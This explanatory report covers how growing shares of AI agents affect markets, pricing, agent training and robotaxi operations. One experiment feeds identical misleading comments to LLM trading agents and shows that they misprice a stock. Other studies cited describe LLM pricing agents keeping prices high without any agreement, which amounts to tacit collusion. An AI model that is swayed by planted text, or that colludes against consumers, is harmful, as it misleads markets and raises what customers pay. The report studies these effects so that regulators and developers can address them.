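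This shared error affects the market more as the AI share grows. If AI agents make up a share α of a large population and everyone else's errors are independent, the variance of the average error is α²ρσ². At a 10% share, this variance is a hundredth of its level in an all-AI market, and at 50% it is a quarter. Tests run while AI agents are rare could therefore miss the problem almost entirely.

People share errors too. Let the shared part of the error have variance A among AI agents and H among humans, and suppose that the two are unrelated. The population's average error then has the smallest variance when the AI share is

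H / (A + H).

If the AI agents' shared variance is a quarter of the humans', the best AI share is 80%. Keeping a fifth of the traders human makes the variance 20% lower than in an all-AI market, even though the humans are less accurate.

This benefit shrinks if humans and AI agents tend to be wrong in the same direction, and some evidence suggests they do. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, simulated stock markets in which every trader was a language model, including markets with 20 copies of one model. As human investors are known to do, the agents sold shares that had gained value, held on to those that had lost it, and expected recent price movements to continue.

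### Language models in a simulated market

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how closely language models' trades agree. They gave seven models the same 64 scenarios, which differed in the gap between the share's price and its value, how the price had been moving, how volatile it was and what analysts thought. They averaged five answers from each model to each scenario, then estimated how strongly each model's trades responded to the gap and subtracted that response. For each of the 21 pairs of models, they calculated how closely the remaining parts of the trades matched.

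The correlation was higher for pairs of more capable models, whether the researchers measured capability by a test of knowledge and reasoning or by people's ratings of chatbots. Overall, the shared variance was 0.010, about half of a single model's variance of 0.021. By the formula above, even a very large number of such models would be equivalent to only about two independent ones.

The rise with capability is less certain than the small p-values (0.001 or less) suggest, because the 21 pairs reuse the same seven models. A weaker model may also give more erratic answers, which would lower its correlation with the others even if it had the same bias. The part of a trade that the price gap doesn't explain isn't necessarily a mistake, since responding to other information in a scenario may be sensible.

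Ross and colleagues found no significant effect of two models coming from the same company. But the paper lists two models from each of four companies, so if the seven models came from that list, only three of the 21 pairs shared a company. That is too few to conclude that using models from different companies makes no difference.

The researchers then built a market for one stock whose value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. AI agents traded alongside noise traders, who bought and sold random amounts. The agents in each market all used the same model and received an imperfect estimate of the stock's value. As the proportion of traders that were AI agents rose from zero to 100%, the average gap between price and value fell steadily for all three models tested. In the all-AI markets, the average gap was 1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 with Claude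 Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable model, did worst because it traded more cautiously when it detected a mispricing.

The steady improvement follows largely from how the market works. Suppose AI agents would close 10% of the gap in each round if they were the only traders. If they made up 20% of traders, they would close 2%. Ten rounds after a jump of 20, the gap would be about 7 in the all-AI market and 16 in the mixed one. Noise traders have no opinion about the stock's value, so any trader with a roughly correct estimate would improve on them. The experiment doesn't show that AI agents price stocks better than human investors do.

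In another version, all the agents saw the same eight comments each round, claiming that the estimate of the stock's value was 25% to 30% too high and telling them to trade on a lower one. The gap between price and value then grew, rather than shrank, as the proportion of AI agents rose, and in all-AI markets it reached five to seven times its level with noise traders alone. Every order moved the price in the right direction when the comments were generic and mixed, but with the misleading comments only 68% of Gemini's orders did, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's.

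Ross and colleagues ran each setting only three times with the comments and five times without them. The reversal is large and appeared with all three models, so its direction is fairly secure, but with so few runs the exact multiple is uncertain. The experiment also had no version in which different agents saw different misleading comments, so it can't separate the effect of being misled from the effect of all being misled by the same comments.

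Noise traders probably also make the damage look worse, because they don't trade against a wrong price. If the other traders instead knew the true value and traded as forcefully as the AI agents, who believe it is 20% lower, the price would settle too low by 20% times the AI share. That is 4% at a share of 0.2 and 16% at 0.8. With only noise traders on the other side, even a few misled agents could eventually push the price down by the full 20%, though more slowly than many would.

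### What prices reveal and who gains from better AI

People use prices to learn, so accuracy is not the only measure of a price. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) shows that better AI can make a price more useful to some of these people and less useful to others.

Suppose one investor visits a supplier and learns that orders are unexpectedly strong, while another uses AI to find a subtle pattern in published reports. Both trade and move the price, but only the first adds a fact that wasn't already public. An investor with better AI can work out more from the published reports, so private information like the supplier's orders changes their forecast less. They then trade less on that information, and less of it reaches the price.

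Less capable investors can still gain, because the price now reflects an analysis of public data that they couldn't do themselves. In Shimao's experiment with neural networks that learned to forecast and trade, wider adoption of the advanced system made seeing the price 12.4% more valuable to an observer with a simple model, but 6.8% less valuable to one with an advanced model. Ross and colleagues' market couldn't show this kind of loss, because its traders had no private facts to discover.

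The benefit of upgrading from the simple system to the advanced one fell 44%, from 0.0213 to 0.0119 in the model's units. Those who upgrade late get less for the same cost because the price already reflects much of what the advanced system would work out. Those who upgraded early also see their advantage shrink, but they have already had the larger gains.

An upgrade that costs 0.015, for example, is worth buying at the lowest level of adoption tested but not at the highest. If the benefit falls in a straight line between those levels, adoption stops about two thirds of the way up. A late adopter might do better to keep a cheaper system, learn from prices and spend the savings on finding facts that aren't in the public record, though Shimao didn't test that plan.

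Even investors who kept the old system traded less on their private clues after retraining their models on the new prices, and this accounted for much of the further loss of new information.

These neural-market figures come from three training runs in which only investors with 55% of the market could upgrade, and the trading rules hadn't fully settled when the experiment ended. Across 58,807 quarterly results from American companies, adding current market information such as the share price reduced a simple model's forecasting error by 0.60% and a richer model's by 0.14%. This supports the idea that prices help simple forecasters more, but it doesn't show that AI adoption has changed what prices reveal.

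### When one petrol station adopts, and when all do

Stock traders who use the same method reduce one another's profits, but shops that use the same pricing method can increase one another's profits, because a shop earns more when its rival's prices stay high.

Suppose two petrol stations each earn €100 an hour at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns €160 an hour until the other responds, and then both earn €60 an hour for three hours before prices recover. Undercutting gains €60 for every hour the rival takes to respond and later costs €120, so it pays only if the response takes more than two hours. If the rival has software that matches a cut within five minutes, undercutting gains at most €5 and still costs €120. If only one station has the software, that station can still profit by undercutting its slower rival, so high prices are safe from undercutting only when both stations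 respond quickly.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found this pattern in Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. Clark and Ershov, who both worked on that study, put the increase at almost 40% compared with similar places where no station had adopted it (*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, 2023). Across all stations, adoption raised margins by about 15%, but stations without local competitors gained nothing, which suggests the software weakened competition rather than just helping stations to judge demand. Where all the local stations had adopted it, they also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no quicker to follow a price rise.

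Nobody published which stations used the software, so the researchers inferred it. They looked for sudden changes in four measures, such as how often a station changed its price and how fast it responded to rivals, and counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes occurred within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test. Stations with rising margins may have been more likely to adopt, so to reduce this bias the researchers estimated the effect from how widely each station's brand had adopted. They couldn't tell whether neighbouring stations used the same software or different products. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies.

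The relevant share here is the share among local rivals. If 20% of stations adopt the software at random, both stations have it in only 4% of two-station markets, and just one has it in 32%. Both have it in 25% of these markets when the national share is 50%, and in 81% when it is 90%. An early study could therefore find almost no effect on average prices, even if the software raised prices a great deal wherever every station had it. Real adoption is less random, since stations of one brand often adopt together.

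Prices can rise even when only some sellers adopt pricing algorithms. Brown and MacKay explain in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* that software lets a company commit to reacting to its competitors. A slower seller that expects an immediate response has less reason to cut its price. According to Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), Brown and MacKay's research shows that all sellers' prices rise when some can change prices faster than others. The German result is therefore good evidence about small local petrol markets, but a poor basis for a general rule that prices won't rise until every seller has adopted.

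### Language models as sellers

Lee tested whether prices stay high when the sellers use different AI models. Four simulated companies set prices simultaneously in each of 200 rounds. They couldn't communicate, and their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of coordination. If all four charged the competitive price of about 1.33, each would earn 0.08 per round, compared with 0.20 if they all charged 2.05, the best price for the group. A company that cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would earn 0.34 and reduce their earnings to 0.08 each, so keeping prices high meant passing up a larger immediate profit.

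Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79% of the possible extra profit, four copies of a small Gemini model captured 72%, and four copies of a DeepSeek model captured 24%. Four copies of GPT-5 nano captured none of it because their prices drifted so high that too many customers bought nothing.

Mixing the models didn't reliably lower the sellers' profits. When the Gemini model, which opened with the highest prices, shared a market with another model, sellers earned more than the two models did in separate markets. Sellers earned less in mixed markets with Claude, which followed its rivals' price cuts. Only the market with one copy of each model earned sellers significantly less than the average single-model market. Among the three models that kept prices high, Gemini earned the least in mixed markets, because the others charged a few cents less and took its customers. A regulator that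 punished only the company that raised prices first could therefore miss those that profited most.

Prices also depend on how a company uses a model. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied markets where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Language models that were shown all recent prices and set a new price each round could keep prices high when they competed with one another. Models that were shown only a summary and updated their pricing rule every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price.

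By contrast, these slower-updating models profited against most conventional learning algorithms by undercutting them while the algorithms were still learning. This suggests that the first seller to use a language model may lower prices, while a market full of language models may raise prices if they all monitor one another closely. Neither experiment tested this directly or included human sellers, and Lee's markets had an AI share of 100% throughout.

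An instruction to avoid collusion can greatly lower prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), it reduced them to between $1.03 and $1.05, close to cost and below the level ordinary competition would produce. But Lee cites another experiment, in which companies chose quantities instead of prices. Outside enforcement reduced collusion there, but a ban in the instructions did not. A seller also has little reason to include such an instruction if it lowers profits.

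Competition authorities also have difficulty acting because most countries' laws forbid agreements between companies, and software that learns to match price cuts may keep prices high without one. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of the pricing software that petrol stations use, which would show how many local rivals share a supplier. They also suggest testing software in simulated markets and flagging any that keeps prices high by punishing price cuts. Such a test should vary how many rivals use the software, since a product could look harmless against slow competitors and still raise prices when every seller uses it.

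### What financial safeguards can do

Financial supervisors have warned about AI agents acting alike. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, lists the Bank of England and the International Organization of Securities Commissions among the bodies that identified herding and dependence on a few suppliers as risks in 2025. Ross and colleagues cite a December 2025 report from the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system. The committee warned that institutions using similar models for trading and risk management may behave more alike, become harder to supervise and rely on faulty outputs.

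Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, finds that the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, has similar concerns but also expects AI to improve monitoring and efficiency. Gong also points out that such discussions rarely connect the risks to how the systems work. That connection matters for choosing safeguards, because a safeguard that reduces one kind of correlated behaviour can fail to reduce another.

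A circuit breaker temporarily stops trading after prices fall by a set amount. This can interrupt a chain of automatic sales and give people time to find out what has happened. But a market-wide breaker set at a 7% fall, the level in Kohli's model, would not have stopped trading in August 2007, because the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell by only about 3% on the worst of the three days. The losses built up in particular combinations of shares. A pause also doesn't correct false beliefs, so agents that still trusted the misleading comments when trading resumed would go on selling.

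Kohli compared several safeguards in a simulation of AI agents that manage people's savings. The agents form opinions about 20 stocks, and many also follow automatic rules for reducing risk, such as selling when prices become more volatile or halving a client's holdings after a 15% loss. Kohli measured danger by how far the agents' own trading pushed the market down in the worst 1% of five-day periods. This drop grew roughly with the square root of the AI share, so doubling the share increased it by about 40%.

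Spreading customers among more AI companies changed this figure by only 0.2%. Three other measures together reduced it by 63% without making clients worse off: giving agents different risk limits, spreading their sales over several days, and restricting their trading when too many of them were active. Different limits worked best for rules based on volatility, because the agents no longer all sold at the same level. Spreading out sales worked best for rules based on losses.

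Having more suppliers still helped somewhat. One company accounted for 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, and in the simulation, a failure or attack at a single supplier had almost six times the effect at this concentration that it had in a diversified market. But models from different companies also had correlated opinions. At that concentration, the agents' opinions were equivalent to those of about 2.0 independent investors, and even perfect diversity would have raised this only to 3.5. A rule that requires several suppliers therefore protects better against one supplier's failure than against an error that most models share.

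The finding that more suppliers barely reduce market-wide selling depends on how Kohli built the simulation. The agents mostly move money between stocks in response to their opinions, but the risk rules make them sell part of their holdings in every stock at once. Those rules are the same whichever company supplies the model. If AI companies also supplied the risk rules, and those rules differed, using several suppliers could reduce market-wide selling.

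## Training agents for a changing mix of humans and AI

How an AI agent treats others depends largely on the partners it trained with. A developer who expects the agent to meet mostly people can train it with recordings or models of people, and one who expects it to meet mostly AI agents can train it with other AI agents, but the mix it meets may change after training.

### Fitting a policy to the mix

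In reinforcement learning, a program learns from a numerical reward by trial and error, and its rule for choosing actions is called a policy. If a policy earns H on average with humans and A with AI agents, its expected reward is

(1 − α)H + αA.

The best policy for a population is the one with the highest total at that population's AI share.

Suppose a human-like policy earns 1.0 with humans and 0.6 with AI agents, while a self-taught one earns 0.4 and 1.5. Their totals are 1 − 0.4α and 0.4 + 1.1α, which are equal at α = 0.4. The human-like policy is better below that share and the self-taught one above it. In general, if changing policy loses L in each meeting with a human and gains G in each meeting with an AI agent, it pays once

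α > L/(L + G).

Here L is 0.6 and G is 0.9. If people learned to work with the self-taught agents, and the agents then earned 0.7 with humans instead of 0.4, the threshold would fall to 25%.

The figure of 1.5 assumes that the other AI agents are self-taught too. A self-taught agent does no better with an AI agent that has a human-like policy than with a person. The right time to switch therefore depends on the share of partners who use the self-taught convention, and an operator who counted every AI agent might switch too early.

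### Why self-play can settle on the wrong convention

In self-play, an agent practises against copies of itself, which improve as it does. This works well in two-player games such as chess, where one side's loss is the other's gain, so an opponent's mistake can only help. But in a shared task, a partner's unexpected move can spoil the result for both. Many conventions may also work equally well between copies, so the reward does not favour the one people use.

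*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and make onion soup. The researchers recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens. They used half the recordings to train a model of human play for agents to practise with, and the other half to train a second model that stood in for people in the tests.

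Self-taught agents did very well with copies of themselves, but they struggled to match a program that imitated people when paired with the simulated person. Agents that had trained with the human model did much better. In one kitchen, the self-taught agents used only the upper of two pots and stood waiting for its soup while their partner filled the lower one. In another, they would only go round the kitchen in one direction, and they kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

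A test with 60 people gave a similar but weaker result. The agent that had practised with the human model did best in three kitchens and about as well as the best self-taught agent in the other two. People learned the agents' habits and worked around them, which the simulated person couldn't do. The researchers left out games in which people weren't trying to cooperate. With those games included, the advantage over ordinary self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

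The board game Diplomacy shows what happens when a single agent of one kind plays among agents of another kind. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and give their orders at the same time. One unit can support another's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly. In the version without negotiation, players have to guess what the others will do.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. They compared it with SearchBot, an earlier agent based on human games. The seven players' scores in each game add up to 100%, so equally good players average 14.3%.

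| The agent on its own | Score against six SearchBots | Score against six copies of DORA |
|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% |
| DORA | 11.0% | – |
| DORA from a second training run | – | 3.2% |
| Agent that began with human games, then used self-play | 36.3% | 3.2% |

One DORA did somewhat worse than average among human-like agents, and one SearchBot did extremely badly among DORAs. In both cases, the lone agent would have done better as another copy of the majority. The experiment didn't include more even mixtures, so it doesn't show at what proportion the better choice switches from one agent to the other.

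The two DORAs also clashed with each other, though their training differed only in its random starting point. Self-taught agents may therefore be incompatible with each other as well as with humans. In a two-player version of the game, where there is nobody to cooperate with, DORA averaged 87% against top human players.

### Keeping self-play close to human behaviour

A developer can keep the benefits of self-play but penalise the agent for moving away from human habits. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, did this by having an agent maximise

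expected reward − λ × distance from human play.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/τ(a)], where π(a) is the agent's probability of taking action a and τ(a) is the probability in a model that imitates people. For a single choice in which action a has expected reward Q(a), the best π(a) is proportional to

τ(a) e^(Q(a)/λ).

Suppose people choose action X 90% of the time and action Y 10%, but Y earns one point more. The agent chooses Y 23% of the time with λ = 1 and 94% of the time with λ = 0.2. A developer could therefore lower λ as self-taught partners become more common. But if people chose Y only once in a million times, the agent with λ = 0.2 would choose it only about once in 6,700. Even a small penalty can therefore keep an agent from adopting a much better convention that people hardly use.

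The resulting agent, Diplodocus, assumed that other players followed human habits to varying degrees, but mostly used a very small λ for its own moves. In a tournament with 62 people, each game had six humans and one AI agent. The humans knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was. Over 50 games each, two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26%, and DORA averaged 13%. An agent that had learned the best reply to imitated humans averaged 23%, but standard errors of about 4 points make that result too close to Diplodocus's to tell them apart. The gap was clearer against a varied population of AI agents, where the two versions of Diplodocus averaged 28% and 29% and the best-reply agent averaged 18%. An agent fitted closely to one kind of partner may therefore do worse when its partners change.

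A small amount of human data can help considerably in training AI drivers. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) rewarded simulated cars only for reaching their destinations and penalised them for crashing or leaving the road. Some cars were also penalised for departing from a model trained on a small sample of human driving. They tested each car among replays of recorded human drivers and among copies of itself.

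| Training | At-fault collisions with replayed humans | Collisions with copies |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Self-play and 30 minutes of human driving | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Imitation of 52 days of human driving | 1.6% | 6.1% |
| Practice only among replayed humans | 0.2–0.3% | 0.8–1.2% |

Adding thirty minutes of human driving data to self-play training reduced collisions with both human and AI partners, so on collisions alone a developer should include it whatever the AI share. It also lengthened the average trip from 3.8 to 6.4 seconds, and the cars left the road more often among replayed humans (1.4% against 0.6%). The imitators did worst with their own copies, which suggests that copying people is not enough to make AI agents compatible with one another.

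Agents that practised only among replayed human drivers had the fewest at-fault collisions with those drivers, but more collisions with their own copies than agents trained by self-play with human data. With the midpoints of those ranges, L is 0.45 and G is 0.8, so self-play with human data becomes the better method above an AI share of about 36%. This figure is rough because it treats all these collisions as equally bad and assumes that an agent's AI partners are always its copies. The replayed drivers also couldn't react to the cars around them. In the 200 hardest scenes, the at-fault rate for cars trained with human data rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

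### Driving learned without human data

Self-play can also train cars to cope with human-like traffic without any recordings of human driving. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in a system called Gigaflow. They tested it in 44,097 scenes based on Waymo's recordings, where the other cars followed the paths of real drivers but a standard formula controlled their speed. The policy had 187 collisions, and the researchers judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the rest, another car drove into the policy's car or the scene began with a collision already in progress.

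The variety of drivers in training is probably part of the explanation. Each simulated driver had its own random weights for safety, comfort and obeying the rules, so some were cautious, others often ran red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. Because no driver could see another's weights, the policy couldn't rely on everyone driving the same way. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) similarly trained an Overcooked agent with partners that followed different conventions. In a test with 25 people, the agent scored higher in one kitchen than an expert human partner did.

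Gigaflow's rewards also contained a good deal of human convention. They penalised running red lights and stop signs and favoured keeping to the lane. Cornelisse and colleagues count nine reward terms that its developers had to tune individually. Gigaflow shows that a car can learn to drive among human-like traffic without recordings of human driving, but it does not show that human rules emerge from self-play alone.

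In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained smaller models on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with no penalty for failing to yield at stop lines, and the models didn't learn the rule. In 63 tests, two cars using the same policy approached a junction, one on the main road and the other on a side road with a stop line. They never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the tests, and hiding the stop lines changed the outcome only once. The cars settled who went first in a way that worked between copies of the same policy but ignored the stop line, which a human driver would rely on.

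*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that self-play without human trajectories also beat direct imitation in systems that drive from sensor data. However, a system with extra simulated training data had the best overall score, 54.7, compared with 50.1 for self-play.

### Language models with human partners

Language models learn from human text, so they start much closer to human habits than DORA did. But the mixed tangram pairs studied by Jones and colleagues showed that this doesn't make them good partners in every task. Jones and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Vaduguru and others in which models failed to form conventions without special training, but did form them with human listeners when the training rewarded both success and short messages. This suggests rewarding agents for being understood, rather than just prompting them to sound human.

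More capable models seem better at deciding when to involve a person. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026), a language model and a human each controlled a figure in a maze, and the pair had to reach a target in as few turns as possible. On each turn, the model decided whether to move its own figure or let the human move. The three models that could reliably solve the maze alone nearly always moved their own figure when the human had no advantage. When the human had the shorter route, they let the human move in about 80% of first decisions. The weakest model, Command R, did not distinguish between the two cases. The three models adapted to their partner's position in the maze, which is easier to observe than what kind of partner it is.

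### Recognising the partner

In the example above, a conditional policy that always recognised its partner would earn 1.0 with humans and 1.5 with self-taught agents, or 1 + 0.5α on average, and would beat both fixed policies at every share between 0% and 100%. If it misjudged one partner in ten, it would still be the best of the three for shares between about 7% and 86%. Outside that range, it would lose more by misjudging the common kind of partner than it gained with the rare kind.

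An agent can tell what kind of partner it has from a declaration, such as a radio message between cars, or from the partner's behaviour. Carroll and colleagues suggest preparing several models of human players and choosing the one that best fits the partner's actions. The agent can combine this evidence with the AI share of the population. Suppose one way of approaching a junction is four times as common among self-taught cars as among human drivers. At an AI share of 10%, seeing it once raises the probability that a car is self-taught to 31%, and a second, independent sign raises it to 64%. The agent should use the self-taught policy once this probability exceeds 40%, the same threshold as for the AI share of the population. At a share of 20%, one sign is enough, because it raises the probability to 50%.

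Partners' declarations are most reliable when both sides want to use the same convention, because neither gains by lying about which one it follows. They are least reliable in contests over who yields. When two cars want the same gap, for example, a cautious automated car does better if others take it for a human. Agents in such contests would need identification that is hard to fake.

### What disclosure does to cooperation

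Telling people that a partner was an AI made little difference in Mutzner and colleagues' public goods game, but in Karpus and colleagues' trust game, American players returned an AI agent's trust less than half as often as a human's.

Communication may remove much of this difference when people meet the same partner repeatedly. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an AI chatbot or another person. When they could exchange messages, even just once, they cooperated with the AI at least as much as with a human. But their most common strategy with humans was tit for tat, which copies the partner's last move, while with the AI it was to always cooperate. These strategies are hard to tell apart when nearly everyone cooperates. If people do use different strategies, they may be slower to respond when an AI partner starts exploiting them.

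Hiding an agent's identity doesn't make people treat it like a person. In *Testing the Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans*, Flamino, Modi and colleagues (2024) held debates about diet and told participants only afterwards that some of the other debaters were AI. People changed their opinion after 4 of 134 conversations with agents (3%), compared with 39 of 295 with other people (13%). Because participants didn't know which debaters were AI, the gap must have come from how the agents debated. The agents ran on GPT-4 and Llama 2, so the gap may be different with current models.

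An AI agent can disclose that it is an AI to other agents without disclosing it to people. A self-driving car, for example, could identify itself to other cars by radio without carrying a marking that encourages pedestrians to step out in front of it. This is harder to justify in a conversation, because a person may reasonably want to know who is trying to persuade them.

### When everyone sees the same action

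An agent can treat humans and AI agents differently only if it can act separately towards each. For example, a shop with one posted price charges every customer the same, and a car entering a junction cannot go for some drivers and wait for others.

Suppose half the population is self-taught, and an agent in the earlier example meets three others at once, with its reward averaged over the three. All three are the same kind in only a quarter of meetings. In the rest, the agent has to choose one policy for a mixed group. It does best to use the self-taught policy if at least two of the three are self-taught. It then averages 1.06, compared with 1.25 when it meets partners one at a time. In very large groups, the average falls to 0.95, which is what an agent would get by always using the self-taught policy.

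Some public actions can suit both humans and AI. In a group conversation, an agent can give a tangram a short name for people and add a geometric description for other agents, though this makes the message longer. When no action suits both, the agent again has to choose a fixed policy for its current mix of partners.

### Estimating the share and switching

An operator should estimate the share of AI agents by counting the AIs among those its own agents have recently met, separately for each place and kind of interaction. It should not ask people to estimate the share, because they judged it badly in Ezaki and colleagues' road experiment.

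Recognition errors can distort this count. If the operator correctly identifies a fraction t of self-taught partners and mistakes a fraction f of the others for self-taught ones, and a fraction p of all partners appear to be self-taught, the true share is

(p − f)/(t − f).

In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, 83% of people with an AI partner recognised it as an AI, and 12% of those with a human partner thought it was an AI. With those error rates, if 10% of partners were AIs, people would judge 19% to be AIs. The formula corrects this distortion, but to get the same precision as with perfect recognition, the operator would need more than three times as many meetings at a true share of 10%, and about twice as many at 40%.

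Even with perfect recognition, an estimate based on 400 meetings has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points when the true share is 40%. If an operator made a new estimate every week and switched policy whenever it crossed 40%, the policy would change about every second week even if the true share stayed at 40%. Each change could confuse partners who had just got used to the previous policy.

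Using a separate threshold for switching in each direction prevents most of this flipping. For example, the operator could switch to the self-taught policy when the estimate rises above 45%, and back when it falls below 35%. If the true share is 40%, chance alone would then cause a switch only about once a year. Waiting until 45% loses little, since at that share the human-like policy earns 0.82 and the self-taught one 0.895. The thresholds should be further apart when estimates are noisier or switching is more expensive.

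Adapting an agent's behaviour to a new mix of humans and AI need not require retraining. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues made driving style an input to Gigaflow's policy, so an operator can make it more cautious or aggressive without retraining. A developer could add the local share of AI agents as another input and train the agent across the full range of shares.

### Why developers may wait for one another

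Suppose two companies each supply 30% of a population and the other 40% are humans. All the AI agents start with the human-like policy, so everyone earns 1.0 per meeting. The table shows what the first and second companies would earn per meeting under each combination of policies.

| | Second company human-like | Second company self-taught |
|---|---|---|
| First company human-like | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.88 and 0.73 |
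| First company self-taught | 0.73 and 0.88 | 1.06 and 1.06 |

Both companies would gain if they switched together, but one that switched alone would fall from 1.00 to 0.73. A company should switch only if it is more than 60% sure that the other will too. A company that switched first would recover its loss only after both had used the new convention for 4.5 times as long as it had waited for its rival.

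A small trial would make waiting look even better. If a company that supplied 70% of the population switched all its agents to the new policy, they would earn 1.17. If it switched only a random 2% of them, those agents would earn about 0.42, because they would almost never meet one another. A trial of every agent in one city would give a fairer result.

Humans can be better off when companies wait to switch. If humans earn what a human-like policy earns, the joint switch would cut their reward from 1.00 to 0.76, and their total loss would be bigger than the companies' total gain. In this example, AI agents as a group gain from switching once their share of the population is above about 55%, but the average reward for the whole population rises only once that share is above two thirds. A government that helped companies switch together should therefore also consider the effect on people.

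Developers would also have to agree on the convention. Two companies that each used self-play could end up with agents as incompatible as the two DORAs. A shared technical standard could prevent this on the road, but an agreement between rival sellers on how to set prices could be illegal collusion.

When agents deal with one partner at a time, developers don't have to switch conventions together. Each can train its agents to use the new convention only with partners that declare they know it, and the human convention with everybody else. The first company to do this loses nothing with humans or its rival's agents, and gains whenever its own agents meet. Developers still have a reason to wait for each other when actions are public, such as driving through a crowded junction, because one choice has to suit everybody present.

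## Risks while the AI share is rising

Even an agent whose policy suits the current mix of partners can get stuck and need a person to step in. As a company adds agents, it may keep using a procedure for stepping in that it wrote for a few, and find out only in an emergency that the procedure no longer works.

### A safeguard from the early days

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at dark junctions and in traffic lanes. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars sent requests at about the same time that a backlog formed and some cars waited in the road for an answer. Waymo had introduced these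 checks "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment". The checks had worked in smaller power cuts, and the company said it was now changing them to match its current scale.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed together with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, gives the city's account. Waymo disclosed that 829 of its cars were operating in the affected area and that they stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times. In 96% of cases the car eventually drove on. That left up to 64 cases in which somebody had to fetch the car, and SFCTA, the county's transport planning authority, counted at least 63. Stranded cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and a bus by 41, and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. Dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on 31 calls to Waymo's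 hotline for emergency crews, apparently mostly on hold. The city's agencies acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the power cut.

A short queue can become a long one without anything new going wrong. Suppose the staff can answer 300 requests an hour. If 400 arrive each hour, the backlog grows by 100 an hour, and after three hours a car that asks for help waits an hour. This fits an account reported by The Voice of San Francisco, in which a Waymo product director told the city's supervisors that the cars coped early in the blackout but that the requests became too many as it continued into the evening.

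A large fleet can also have less help per car than a small one without ever seeming short of staff on an ordinary day. Suppose each car needs help 2% of the time, independently of the others, and the company wants enough staff at least 99.5% of the time. It needs 4 people for 50 cars but only 27 for 800, because the share of cars needing help at any moment varies less in a large fleet. If a power cut then makes one car in ten need help at once, the small fleet has 4 people for 5 cars, while the large one has 27 people for 80. Waymo wouldn't tell the supervisors how many remote operators it has for each car, so it isn't clear whether something like this happened.

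Stopping when unsure is a sensible rule for a single automated car, but it becomes riskier as the share of automated cars grows, because one stopped car can block everybody behind it. If a dark junction makes one automated car in twenty stall, the chance that at least one of 20 cars on a narrow street stalls is 2% when 2% of cars are automated, 18% when a fifth are, and 56% when four fifths are. Smith, a law professor, points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the robotaxis in December were blocking other robotaxis, which is hard to resolve if the system treats each car as independent. Smith also suspects that operators lack good methods for deciding which requests to answer first.

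Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent fault in the cars' software. There had been a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times during an emergency without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

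### The fireworks of 4 July

After the power cut, Waymo promised to improve its emergency response. Just over six months later, its cars got stuck again at San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks, which drew more than 100,000 people to the city. More than 30 Waymo cars blocked the show's only parking area for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026), and others stopped in traffic lanes. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) noted that some ran out of power and needed a tow, though nobody reported injuries.

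Chang (2026), in *Executive Director's Report*, told the county's transport board that this happened even though the company and the city had coordinated in advance. The mayor also cited reports that the manual overrides for public safety staff had not worked as designed. Waymo responded by listing other big events that had gone well, such as World Cup games, but did not give a cause.

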